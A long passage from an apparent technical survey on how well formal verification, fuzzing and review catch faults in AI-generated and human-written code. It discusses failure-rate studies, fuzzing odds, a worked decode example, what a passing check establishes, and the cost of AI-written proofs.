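FormAI has no human-written programs for comparison. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares generated and human-written C++ programs on 851 programming contest tasks. Each task has up to two accepted human solutions and up to three solutions from each of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. ESBMC found a violation in 56.9% of the generated programs and 60.1% of the human-written ones, counting only programs for which it reached a verdict. A rate near 60% is therefore little evidence that generated code is unusually bad. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) also describes the faults in FormAI as similar in kind to those in human-written code.

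Both rates are so high partly because ESBMC allows any input, including input that the contest rules exclude. In one program by Gemma, the expression `n - 1` overflows only if `n` is the smallest possible integer, which the task does not allow. Integer overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs that failed.

The comparison is rough because ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs. At first it failed to parse 90% of the human-written ones, mostly because they included the header `bits/stdc++.h`, which contest programmers use constantly but none of Gemma's programs contained. After the researchers replaced the header and made two other small edits, the share of human-written programs with a verdict rose from 7% to 59%.

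The result was different when Mahmud and colleagues ran the programs on the contest tests with *sanitizers*, compiler options that add run-time checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour. The sanitizers reported a fault in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones. The odds of a fault were still about twice as high for generated programs after adjusting for how many tests each program passed. These results are better evidence of a real difference because the test inputs follow the contest rules. But among programs that passed every test, only 1.8% of the generated ones had a fault, compared with 3.6% of the human-written ones. Only 19% of generated programs passed every test, so this group is small and probably weighted towards easier problems.

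### Broken by Default

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) reports a similar failure rate for newer language models. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 prompts each for security-sensitive code in C, C++ or Python, then checked the 3,500 outputs with COBALT, a tool built by their company, Cobalt AI. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the outputs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. On an earlier set of 50 prompts, explicitly asking for secure code lowered the average rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

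COBALT first searches for risky patterns, such as `malloc(n * sizeof(T))` without a guard against overflow. If it has a formula for the pattern, it then passes that formula to the SMT solver Z3. For 1,055 outputs, Z3 found values that satisfy the formula, and the paper calls these faults "formally proven". COBALT flagged about 900 other outputs based on the patterns alone.

The paper prints the formula for allocation sizes. For 4-byte elements and a 32-bit `n`, it asks whether there is a solution to

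4n mod 2^32 < n

One solution is n = 2^30 + 1, for which the product wraps to 4. But in the notation of the first section, this formula includes the violation ¬P and omits E, the description of the program's executions, so it contains nothing about the code around the allocation. It has a solution for any ordinary element size above one byte, so finding one shows only that 32-bit multiplication can wrap.

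The original `decode` does have this fault on a machine with a 32-bit `size_t`, but the length check in the repaired version rules it out. A formula that includes this check is

4n mod 2^32 < n ∧ 4 ≤ len < 2^32 ∧ n ≤ (len − 4) / 4

and it has no solution. The printed formula leaves out `len`, so n = 2^30 + 1 still satisfies it. With a 64-bit `size_t`, the size cannot wrap even in the original `decode`.

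COBALT might still pass the repaired `decode`, because its pattern stage looks for guards before Z3 runs. The result would depend on whether the patterns recognise this guard. They could easily miss it, because it compares the count with the message length instead of checking explicitly for overflow.

Blain and Noiseux also tried to trigger seven faults by running the code, and succeeded with six. Four were memory faults in C, consisting of two heap buffer overflows, an out-of-bounds read and an impossibly large allocation. For the other two, they recovered a password from a weak hash and extracted records through an SQL injection. Python blocked the seventh attack. These runs are good evidence for the six faults, but the researchers chose which faults to test, so the result does not show how many of the remaining reports are correct.

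### The comparison with other tools

The paper reports that six other tools missed 97.8% of the faults it calls proven. The test used the earlier set of 50 prompts, with 250 outputs from five language models. COBALT flagged 162 of the outputs and obtained Z3 solutions for 90. Semgrep, Bandit, Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer, FlawFinder and CodeQL together flagged only 2 of those 90, and in both cases Semgrep warned about the string function `strcat`, not the overflow.

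COBALT selected the 90 outputs, so the comparison measures how often the other tools agree with it, not how many real faults they miss. If the intended machine has a 64-bit `size_t`, the other tools may be correct not to flag some of these outputs. Judging by the paper's counts, Semgrep and Bandit also seem to have flagged eight outputs that COBALT did not.

Of the 90 outputs, 22 are in Python, whose ordinary integers never wrap around, so the printed formula cannot describe a fault in their arithmetic. The paper does not explain what Z3 established for these files.

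Blain and Noiseux conclude that only formal verification with an SMT solver can prove that such faults exist. But their comparison does not include a sound analyzer or a bounded model checker such as CBMC, which would include the length check in its formula.

### Recognising their own faults

Blain and Noiseux then asked the five language models to review their own outputs for security faults. They used 89 of the 90 outputs with Z3 solutions, because one request timed out. The language models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18.

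The paper concludes that language models can recognize these faults but don't apply that ability when they write code. This is plausible, but the test can't establish it because the paper reports no results for code without faults. A language model that called every program vulnerable would score 100%. Gemma 7B did this for nearly every program in the study by Dolcetti and colleagues. The paper also doesn't report whether the reviews identified the same fault as COBALT.

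### The newest language models

There seems to be no formal-check failure rate available for the strongest language models of 2026. Blain and Noiseux tested mostly cheaper or older language models and left stronger ones, such as Claude Opus, to future work. Mahmud and colleagues state that they make no claim about frontier models. Studies that use heuristic analyzers, such as the one by Shahid and colleagues, are often no more current.

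Sonar's *New data on code quality* covers somewhat newer language models, but its figures include general "code smells", patterns that may make code harder to maintain. Sonar, which sells a static analyzer, counted 2,225 code smells per million lines for Claude Opus 4.5, 3,044 for Gemini 3 Pro and 3,453 for GPT-5.2. A code smell need not be a fault, so these counts are not failure rates.

### Questions to ask about a failure rate

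A failure rate covers only the code that the checker examined, which may be a small share of the code generated. In *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026), four small language models wrote C++ from requirements documents. The researchers ran ESBMC only on files that compiled and had no empty or placeholder functions, which 6% of the runs produced.

The failure rate also depends on whether violations located in library code are counted. In the same experiment, ESBMC reported a violation in 123 of 293 functions, or 42%. Of these violations, 96 were inside ESBMC's own simplified version of the C++ library, and the other 27 were in the generated code, which gives a rate of 9%. Nobody inspected the reports individually, so some of the 96 may result from a bad call in the generated code, and some of the 27 may need inputs that the program would never supply.

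The choice of tasks can change the result just as much. In *Broken by Default*, COBALT flagged 87% of the outputs for integer arithmetic but only 25% for cryptography. The overall rate of 55.8% weights five such categories equally, which is unlikely to match any particular team's work.

A reader should also check which machine, inputs and loop bounds the checker assumed, and whether anyone confirmed a random sample of its reports. Confirmation is necessary because even a formal tool can be wrong. While working on FormAI-v2, Tihanyi and colleagues found 17 bugs in ESBMC, including errors in its overflow checks and k-induction.

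A study can support the claim that generated code is worse than human-written code only if it checks both kinds, written for the same tasks, in the same way. A team that only wants to know how often its own generated code fails would learn more by checking a random sample of its recent patches and confirming each report by hand.

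## What formal checks find that tests and reviewers miss

A formal check is most valuable when it finds a fault that tests and reviewers would have missed. Such a fault often appears only with a few specific input values, a very large input, or a failure elsewhere, such as in memory allocation.

### Rare inputs

Suppose a function fails for exactly one 32-bit value. If each test picks a value at random, the chance that a million tests include the bad one is

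1 − (1 − 2^−32)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.023%

It takes about 3 billion tests to reach an even chance.

The plausible but wrong repair of `decode`, which rejects a message when `n * sizeof(uint32_t) > len - 4`, is nearly as hard to catch. For a 12-byte message on a 32-bit machine, nine of the 2^32 possible counts pass this check and cause a memory error: 2^30, 2^31, 3 × 2^30, and the two counts after each. A million random 12-byte messages have a 0.2% chance of including any of these counts.

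*Coverage-guided fuzzing* does much better than this. A fuzzer changes a few bytes of a sample input, runs the program and records which branches it took. It keeps any input that reaches new code as a starting point for further changes. Suppose it starts from the valid message `02 00 00 00 07 00 00 00 09 00 00 00` and replaces one random byte with a random value. On average, one attempt in 1,024 sets the fourth byte to 64, 128 or 192, which produces a bad count. But the fuzzer has to run a 32-bit build, because the fault does not exist in a 64-bit build.

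Coverage helps most when a program examines its input in small steps. If a parser compares four bytes with a fixed tag one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, and the fuzzer saves the input that reached it. Finding all four bytes takes about 12,000 attempts for a 12-byte message, compared with 4 billion for guessing them together. If the program compares the whole 32-bit number at once, a nearly correct guess gives no new coverage. Many fuzzers therefore copy constants from the program's comparisons into the input, but this doesn't help if the value that triggers the bug appears nowhere in the program, as with most overflows.

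A fuzzer also needs a visible sign of failure, such as a crash. When the function `align_up` in Claude's C Compiler rounds up to a multiple of 8, it gives a wrong result for only 7 of the 2^64 possible inputs, and it does not crash on any of them. A fuzzer could try one of the seven without detecting the fault. Kani found it by checking a postcondition.

### Large inputs and failure paths

Fuzzers mostly use short inputs because shorter inputs run faster. Suppose a language model declared the loop counter in the repaired `decode` as a 16-bit `uint16_t`. The function would work for every message of up to 65,535 words. With 65,536 words (a message of 262,148 bytes), the counter would wrap to 0 before reaching `n` and the loop would never end. A fuzzer limited to a few thousand bytes would miss this, and so would the CBMC harness with `MAX_LEN` set to 64. WP would catch it because it could not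 prove that the loop variant `n - i` always gets smaller.

Code that handles failures can go untested for years because the failures are rare. Most of the Linux driver bugs that Sun and colleagues fixed were in such code. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a widely used compression library. Language-model agents helped prove 22 theorems about its decoder, and the work exposed undefined behaviour on a path where the decoder receives no input.

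Writing a proof forces the author to decide what should happen in every case, including unusual ones. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from the standard Python interpreter line by line into Lean. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. So far, 4,071 functions have passed review by a second agent, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Typical causes include an object changing a dictionary while Python is searching it, and an error halfway through an update. The theorems are about the Lean copies, so they could be wrong about Python itself wherever the tests missed a difference.

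Faults that depend on timing are hard to find by any method. The testing company Antithesis describes a data race in the database SQLite that had existed since 2010. SQLite's developers could never reproduce it in normal use and had to add special code to trigger it. Many formal tools would miss it too. Kani, for example, assumes that a program has only one thread.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

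A fuzz test already contains most of what a formal check needs. It passes arbitrary bytes to a library and expects the program to finish without crashing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. For a compiled test program B, the theorem has roughly this form:

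for every input x shorter than 64 MB, B(x) exits normally

Claude wrote proofs that programs exit normally, meaning that they do not crash, make a memory error or fail an assertion. Rocq checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article from a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. These proofs are too long for anyone to read, but Rocq checks every step, so people don't have to. They do need to read the theorems and the description of the machine.

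The work found hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One is a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The limit of 64 MB is far above the input sizes a fuzzer would normally try. Bounded model checking would struggle with inputs that long because it might have to unroll a loop millions of times, whereas a proof by induction covers long inputs as easily as short ones.

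These libraries are established open-source projects, so the results show what fuzzing misses, not how often generated code fails. The theorems describe single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory. Checking compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it can hide faults in the source. For example, a proof about a compiled `decode` could succeed despite the sign-bit shift, which another compiler might treat differently.

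The project also included an interpreter for a subset of Python, which Claude wrote in Rust. Claude used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and the real CPython. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. This comparison matters because the proof would not reveal a mistake in the description itself.

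### Known faults that harnesses missed

Harness-based checks need much less work than full proofs but leave more gaps. The harnesses that Amusuo and colleagues wrote for *Do Unit Proofs Work?* ran in 61 seconds on average but missed 15 of the 89 known memory faults (17%), even after changes such as a higher loop bound.

CBMC examines every execution that a harness allows, so a missed fault usually lies outside the harness's loop bounds, assumptions, stubs or selected checks.

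People presumably found most of the known faults through testing, review or use. The harnesses also exposed new faults, so each approach caught some that the other had missed.

### Logic bugs

A crash indicates failure in almost any program, but most wrong behaviour has no such general sign. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules, or invariants, for how the software should work. The study tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

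A language model can review code by reading the source and looking for flaws. It can also write an informal proof, in which it tries to argue that the code is correct and treats each failure to do so as a possible bug. The argument is in ordinary language, so no proof checker confirms it.

*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for 21 logic bugs that developers had already patched. Code review found 11 and informal proofs found 8. When the researchers supplied the invariants that the code should satisfy, informal proofs found all 21. An invariant may reveal where to look, so this result may somewhat overstate how well informal proofs work. It still suggests that the hard part is knowing what the code should do. Formal checkers have the same difficulty, because they can find a logic bug only after someone has stated the rule that the bug breaks.

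The runs also turned up 316 other bugs. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

The researchers also used informal proofs to look for unknown bugs in programs that check other programs. They found more than 100 bugs in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether an eBPF program is safe to run. They also found that the Rust compiler had, since 2019, accepted programs that can read freed memory without any `unsafe` code. One five-line example takes a reference to an array element and then, while still computing an index, frees the memory that holds the element. Miri, the Rust interpreter mentioned in the section on Kani, detects the error when it runs the program.

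### Review by people and language models

Language models have become good at finding security faults by reading code. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects that had been through decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing. Anthropic reports that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had rated high or critical in severity. The reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. These figures don't measure how many faults the model missed.

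Asking a language model for a proof may help it find more bugs. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, used Rocq to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. It is quoted in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) as saying that, in its experience, language models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when they had to construct proofs about the C++ code. Anthropic's study found no such advantage for informal proofs without the invariants. One possible reason is that an informal proof can skip a difficult step, which Rocq would reject.

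Most of this evidence comes from code that people wrote. For generated code, Blain and Noiseux found that language models recognised 79% of the faults flagged in their own code, but the test included no fault-free programs, so it could not measure false alarms. There seems to be even less evidence on what human reviewers catch. He et al. measured how often people reviewed AI-authored changes, but not how many faults the reviewers found. It would be useful to plant faults in generated patches and compare human reviewers, language models and formal checkers on the same patches.

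### Requirements, conventions and speed

People still need to decide what the code should do, as a study of Python libraries shows. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a language model guess properties from documentation and function names, then write tests that try many generated inputs. One test checked that splitting a dictionary into pieces and rejoining them gives back the original, and it exposed a function that kept returning the first piece. A formal tool's built-in checks would have missed this bug because the function didn't crash.

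In a sample of 50 of the 984 bug reports, the researchers judged 56% valid. One mistaken report said that the `easter()` function in the library python-dateutil sometimes returns a date that is not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this is intended, because the function can use the Julian calendar. A formal checker given the same property would have produced the same mistaken report, with a valid counterexample.

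The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because code can pass by satisfying a wrong requirement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. These can take up many lines that people need to review. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

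A reviewer who knows how callers will use `decode` could find problems that none of the checks so far would report. The function returns an array but not its length, so each caller has to read the count from the message again. It also calls `malloc(0)` when the count is 0, and C allows that call to return a null pointer. When it does, a valid empty message looks the same as a failure. Neither problem breaks a rule of C, so a checker would need a contract that covers these cases to report them. Similarly, of BMC-Agent and FM-Agent, only FM-Agent found broken interface promises in VibeOS.

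Conventions are especially hard to write down when a program has many users. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote the core of the service customers use to reach Anthropic's language models. The first version took about a week, but customers often rely on quirks that no test or definition of "correct" covers. The team therefore used the existing Python service as the reference, and groups of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the two.

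Contracts also rarely mention speed. Suppose a language model wrote a version of `decode` that allocates a new array for each word and copies all the earlier words into it. It would return the right result and could meet its full contract. For a message of a million words, about 4 MB, it would copy words roughly 500 billion times. A load test or an attentive reviewer would catch this.

A checker also can't detect a missing feature. If the message format requires a program to reject extra bytes after the last word, `decode` is wrong because it ignores them, but a contract derived from the code would leave out this requirement too.

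### Which method to use for which fault

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each method is to find a fault. "Built-in checks" means a formal tool that looks only for undefined behaviour and crashes.

| Fault | Tests and fuzzing | Review by a person or language model | Formal tool with built-in checks | Formal tool with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad read on most inputs, as in the original `decode` | Likely | Likely | Very likely | Very likely |
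| Memory error on a few values, such as the nine bad counts | Unlikely with random tests, likely with a fuzzer and a good sample input | Possible | Very likely with the right machine settings | Very likely with the right machine settings |
| Memory error that needs a very large input | Unlikely | Possible | Likely with a sound analyzer, unlikely with a low loop bound | Very likely with a deductive verifier |
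| Mishandled failure, such as a null result from `malloc` | Unlikely unless the test simulates the failure | Possible | Likely if the environment model includes the failure | Likely if the environment model includes the failure |
| Race between threads | Unlikely | Possible | Only with a tool that covers threads | Only with a tool that covers threads |
| Wrong result without a crash, such as reversed bytes | Likely if a test checks the result | Likely | No | Very likely if the contract states the result |
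| Broken convention between a function and its callers | Possible | Likely | No | Only if the contract states the convention |
| Slow algorithm | Likely with large test inputs | Likely | No | Unlikely |
| Wrong requirement or missing feature | Possible if users or customers supply the tests | Likely if the reviewer knows what users need | No | No, if the contract has the same mistake |

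## What a passing check establishes, and choosing how much checking to do

CodeQL, Eva, CBMC and WP can each report success on a repaired `decode`, but the four results mean very different things, and the word "verified" hides the differences. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore recommends naming the exact properties that someone has proved and listing everything that the proof takes on trust. Six parts are enough to state most results:

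- the property, such as "no read outside the buffer"
- the inputs that the check covers
- the bound on loop passes, if there is one
- the assumptions about callers and the environment, including any stubs
- the platform, such as a 32-bit processor
- the trusted base

Here is `decode` with all its repairs. `read_u32` also has its cast to `uint32_t`.

```c
uint32_t *decode(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
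    if (len < 4)
        return NULL;
    uint32_t n = read_u32(buf);
    if (n > (len - 4) / 4)
        return NULL;
    uint32_t *out = malloc(n * sizeof(uint32_t));
    if (out == NULL)
        return NULL;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = read_u32(buf + 4 + 4 * i);
    return out;
}
```

The table lists the six parts for a clean result from each tool. Eva starts from the entry point with a 12-byte message, CBMC runs with `MAX_LEN` set to 64 and `--unwind 16`, and WP checks `copy_words`, the annotated version of the loop.

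| Part | CodeQL: no warnings | Eva: no alarms | CBMC: success | WP: every obligation proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No enabled query matches | None of the run-time errors that Eva checks for | No violation of CBMC 6's default checks | The output holds the right words, no other memory changes, the loop ends and no run-time error occurs |
| Inputs | No guarantee for any input | Every 12-byte message | Every message of up to 64 bytes | Every message that the precondition allows |
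| Bound | Not applicable | None | 15 passes, which the unwinding assertion confirms is enough | None |
| Callers and environment | CodeQL's built-in descriptions of library functions | `buf` points to 12 bytes, and `malloc` matches Frama-C's specification | `buf` points to `len` bytes, and `malloc` matches CBMC's version | The caller has checked `n` and supplies two valid blocks that do not overlap |
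| Platform | The build that CodeQL analysed | 32-bit x86 | 64-bit | 64-bit |
| Trusted base | Not applicable, since nothing is proven | Eva, the library specifications and the compiler | CBMC, its solver, its library definitions and the compiler | Frama-C, WP's memory model, the SMT solvers and the compiler |

Only WP's result rules out reversed bytes, but it covers just `copy_words` and `read_u32`. The length check, the call to `malloc` and the null check are in `decode`, which WP has not examined. CBMC examines all of this code, though only for short messages, so both tools are worth running. A developer who ships to a 32-bit device also needs a second CBMC run with `--32`.

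A commit message could report the CBMC result this way: "CBMC 6 found no violation of its default checks in `decode` for any message of up to 64 bytes on a 64-bit machine, with the loop fully unrolled. This assumes that `buf` points to `len` readable bytes and that CBMC, its version of `malloc` and the compiler are correct."

A proof can depend on very specific assumptions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test system, that Linux does not refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash before it reaches its `main` function.

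### What does not follow from a pass

A pass does not give a probability that the code is correct. Counting the inputs does not help, because messages of up to 64 bytes are only about 0.4% of all messages of up to 65 bytes. An estimate needs two other figures: the share p of similar functions that are faulty, and the share d of those faults that the check catches. If correct functions always pass, the share of passing functions that are still faulty is

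p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, the harnesses eventually caught 74 of 89 known memory faults, a detection rate (d) of about 0.83. At that rate, if 10% of a team's functions have such a fault (p = 0.1), about 2% of the functions that pass will still have one. If half of the team's functions have one, about 14% of those that pass will. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when p is higher, and the checker provides neither p nor d.

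A pass also doesn't protect against a caller that breaks the precondition. If a caller passes a 12-byte buffer and sets `len` to 64, the repaired `decode` can read past the end of the buffer. All the results in the table would still be correct, because none of them covers this case.

A pass also does not cover properties that nobody listed. The CBMC harness never frees the array that `decode` returns, but CBMC does not report the leak because its leak check is off by default. Kolyakov and colleagues found that only two of 12 CBMC projects had turned that check on. Across those projects, developers used 97% of the default checks and 53% of the optional ones. The 12 Kani projects used every default check and no optional ones.

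Passing results for individual functions do not necessarily establish a result for the whole program. If `decode` passes for messages of up to 64 bytes and its caller accepts network packets of up to 1,500 bytes, the result does not cover packets longer than 64 bytes. If one function passes on a 32-bit machine and another on a 64-bit machine, neither platform has a passing result for both functions. A combined result covers only the inputs and platforms that the separate results share, and its trusted base includes the trusted base of each separate result.

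C adds another difficulty, because an unverified function can write anywhere in memory and could change `len` between the caller's check and the call to `decode`. In Rust, only `unsafe` code, code in another language or a compiler bug can do this, so a result for one function is easier to use in a larger program.

### When a bounded result is complete

A bounded result is complete when the bound and the environment model cover everything that can happen in the real program. `read_u32` is an easy case because it has no loop and depends on only four bytes, so a harness with four arbitrary bytes covers every input a correct caller can pass.

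For `decode`, the harness leaves out messages longer than 64 bytes. If the message format never needs more than 64 bytes, the developer can put that limit in the code:

```c
if (len < 4 || len > 64)
    return NULL;
```

The harness then no longer needs an assumption about `len`, and the same 16 copies of the loop are enough for messages of every length. This is often the way to get a complete result that takes the least work, and a size limit is sensible for untrusted input anyway. If a limit is unacceptable, k-induction or a deductive proof can remove the bound.

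### What 2,005 existing checks cover

The November 2026 study by Kolyakov and colleagues shows how developers make these choices in practice. It covers 24 open-source projects, chosen partly for their popularity and maturity. The harnesses are short, with a median of seven lines, and only one has more than 100.

| What the harness or its settings include | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one input precondition | 63% |
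| An explicit loop bound | 54% |
| Stubs or contracts in place of called functions, CBMC | 45% |
| Stubs or contracts in place of called functions, Kani | 5% |

Most passes depend on at least one assumption that a reviewer has to judge. The median number of preconditions across all harnesses is one, which makes this review manageable. Only three projects use loop invariants, so results without a loop bound are mostly limited to code with short loops or none.

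The researchers found errors in the stated properties or assumptions of 35 harnesses, and 34 of these still passed. One harness in s2n-tls, Amazon's library for encrypted connections, contains roughly this assertion:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

One assertion is meant to check that two bytes combine to give the stored number. But C applies `==` before `|`, so the assertion holds whenever `hi` is not zero, even if the stored number is wrong. In mlkem-native, an encryption library, a contract meant to check that a buffer has not changed saves the buffer's address instead of its contents, so it compares the buffer with itself. Three other harnesses use `=`, which assigns a value, where they need `==`.

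These errors affect fewer than 2% of the harnesses, although a language model did most of the searching and may have missed some. People wrote most of this code, and only about 5% of the harnesses have signs of AI assistance in their commit histories, so the study can't show how often language models make such mistakes.

The developer can catch many of them by planting a fault that the check should find and confirming that the check fails. For `decode`, this could mean deleting the length check and rerunning CBMC. For a contract that states the decoded words, the developer could also reverse two of the shifts in `read_u32`. If the check still passes, it does not cover that fault.

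The median harness covered 98% of the lines it could reach, and only 7% of harnesses covered less than half. Eight of the low-coverage harnesses stopped before reaching the assertions they were supposed to check. High coverage shows that the checker examined the code, but the property may still be too weak to reveal a fault.

Larger projects tend to have a smaller share of their functions covered by checks. The rank correlation between project size and share covered was −0.85, where −1 would mean that every larger project had a smaller share. In FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, a networking library, calls from the harnesses could reach 85% of the functions, but the checks executed code in only 42%. A project can truthfully say it uses CBMC even if most of its functions have never been checked.

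### How far AI-written proofs change the cost

The main argument for aiming higher is that proofs now take much less effort to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change the economics of formal verification, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however plausible it looks. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects, and that its work with Theorem showed this was no longer true.

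Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, explains in an interview with Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), that although Lean is a large program, users have to trust only its kernel, the small part that checks proofs. They can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have themselves been formally verified. It therefore matters little who or what wrote the proof.

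Recent projects support this argument. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The researchers used Claude Code to help write the proof. The x86 project that Leip describes began in mid-September 2026 and published its first proofs at the end of October. By comparison, Tolmach and Klaus note that seL4, a verified kernel of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work.

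Keles and Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, agree that AI has made proofs easier to produce. But they object that someone still has to decide whether the formal description matches the program and whether the theorem states what users need.

In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the description in the appendix of a well-known paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the strongest language models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

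This objection is weaker for tools that read C or Rust directly. CBMC and WP translate `decode` by fixed rules, so a language model cannot leave out an inconvenient branch. The same problem arises with every stub that a language model writes, though the guards described in the section on harnesses can help.

The gap between the theorem and the real requirement is harder to close. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates them to Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval problems, the system produced programs that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the time. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had not proved that they returned the right result. The other 5.3% had a postcondition, but only 1.9% of accepted programs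 had one that used a definition from the separate specification, though a postcondition can be useful without doing so.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires a link to the specification. Among its verified Rust programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. If the tests and tools were correct, the contracts in the failing programs were too weak or stated the wrong requirement.

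The trusted base can be wrong too. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor that its proofs relied on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. kirancodes found it by fuzzing a verified program that handles compressed data, whose proof did not cover the runtime.

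Agents can make similar mistakes when they build the checking tools. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Claude agents wrote programs that check other solvers' answers. One validator reported full success even though its rules accepted a false proof. The agents' own tests had passed, and only independent review, comparison with other tools and planted faults exposed such errors.

A dispute in February 2026 shows what can happen when users expect a proof to cover more than it does. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified code. In Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan stressed the need to document precisely what a proof covers and assumes, and said the company had begun to revise its documentation.

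Easily produced proofs seem most valuable when the programming language already defines the property. "No undefined behaviour" means the same for every C function, so a language model cannot quietly weaken it, although it can still add a bad assumption. For a project-specific property, such as the correct interpretation of a message, a person has to read the contract, which has become only a little easier. Shlyakhtun and colleagues divided the work this way for the compression library liblzma. Agents wrote proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications and the formal description of the code.

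### Cost, risk and rate of change

Full guarantees for a whole codebase are rarely the best use of a team's time. Category Labs, for example, aims to verify its entire blockchain program but has started with the parts it considers riskiest. A rough calculation can help a team decide which parts deserve more than light checks. A stronger check is worth its cost if

q × L > s / y + r × u

Here q is the number of faults per year that only this check would catch, and L is the cost of one such fault. Setup takes s hours and the code stays in use for y years. The code changes r times a year, and updating the contracts or harnesses takes u hours each time.

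Suppose a deductive proof of a message parser takes 80 hours to set up. The parser stays in use for five years and changes four times a year, and each change needs eight hours of updates to the proof. The work averages 80 / 5 + 4 × 8 = 48 hours a year. If a fault that attackers could exploit would take 500 hours to deal with, the proof saves more time than it takes if it prevents, on average, one such fault every ten years.

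Suppose a web dashboard has the same setup time and lifetime but changes 250 times a year, and each change requires two hours of updates to the proof. The proof then takes 516 hours a year. If a typical display error wastes five hours, the proof would have to prevent more than 100 such errors a year to save time.

These made-up numbers show that updates can matter more than the initial proof. If a language model cut the updates for the dashboard to six minutes of a person's time, the total work would fall to 41 hours a year, and the proof would only have to prevent about eight errors to justify it. The six-minute figure is plausible only if people rarely need to review a changed contract. Frequent changes also create more faults, which raises q, so they favour checks that are quick to rerun. Most existing bounded checks are quick, with Kolyakov and colleagues measuring a median of 0.62 seconds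 for a complete run.

The table applies this reasoning to an imaginary company that sells networked sensors and uses language models to write much of its code.

| Part of the code | Functions | Main risk | Changes | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message parser in C, including `decode` | 40 | Attackers control the input | A few times a year | Heuristic analyzers, Eva, CBMC harnesses, and WP proofs for one small module that computes sizes and copies data |
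| Device drivers in C | 300 | A fault stops the sensor | Monthly | Heuristic analyzers on every patch and generated CBMC harnesses |
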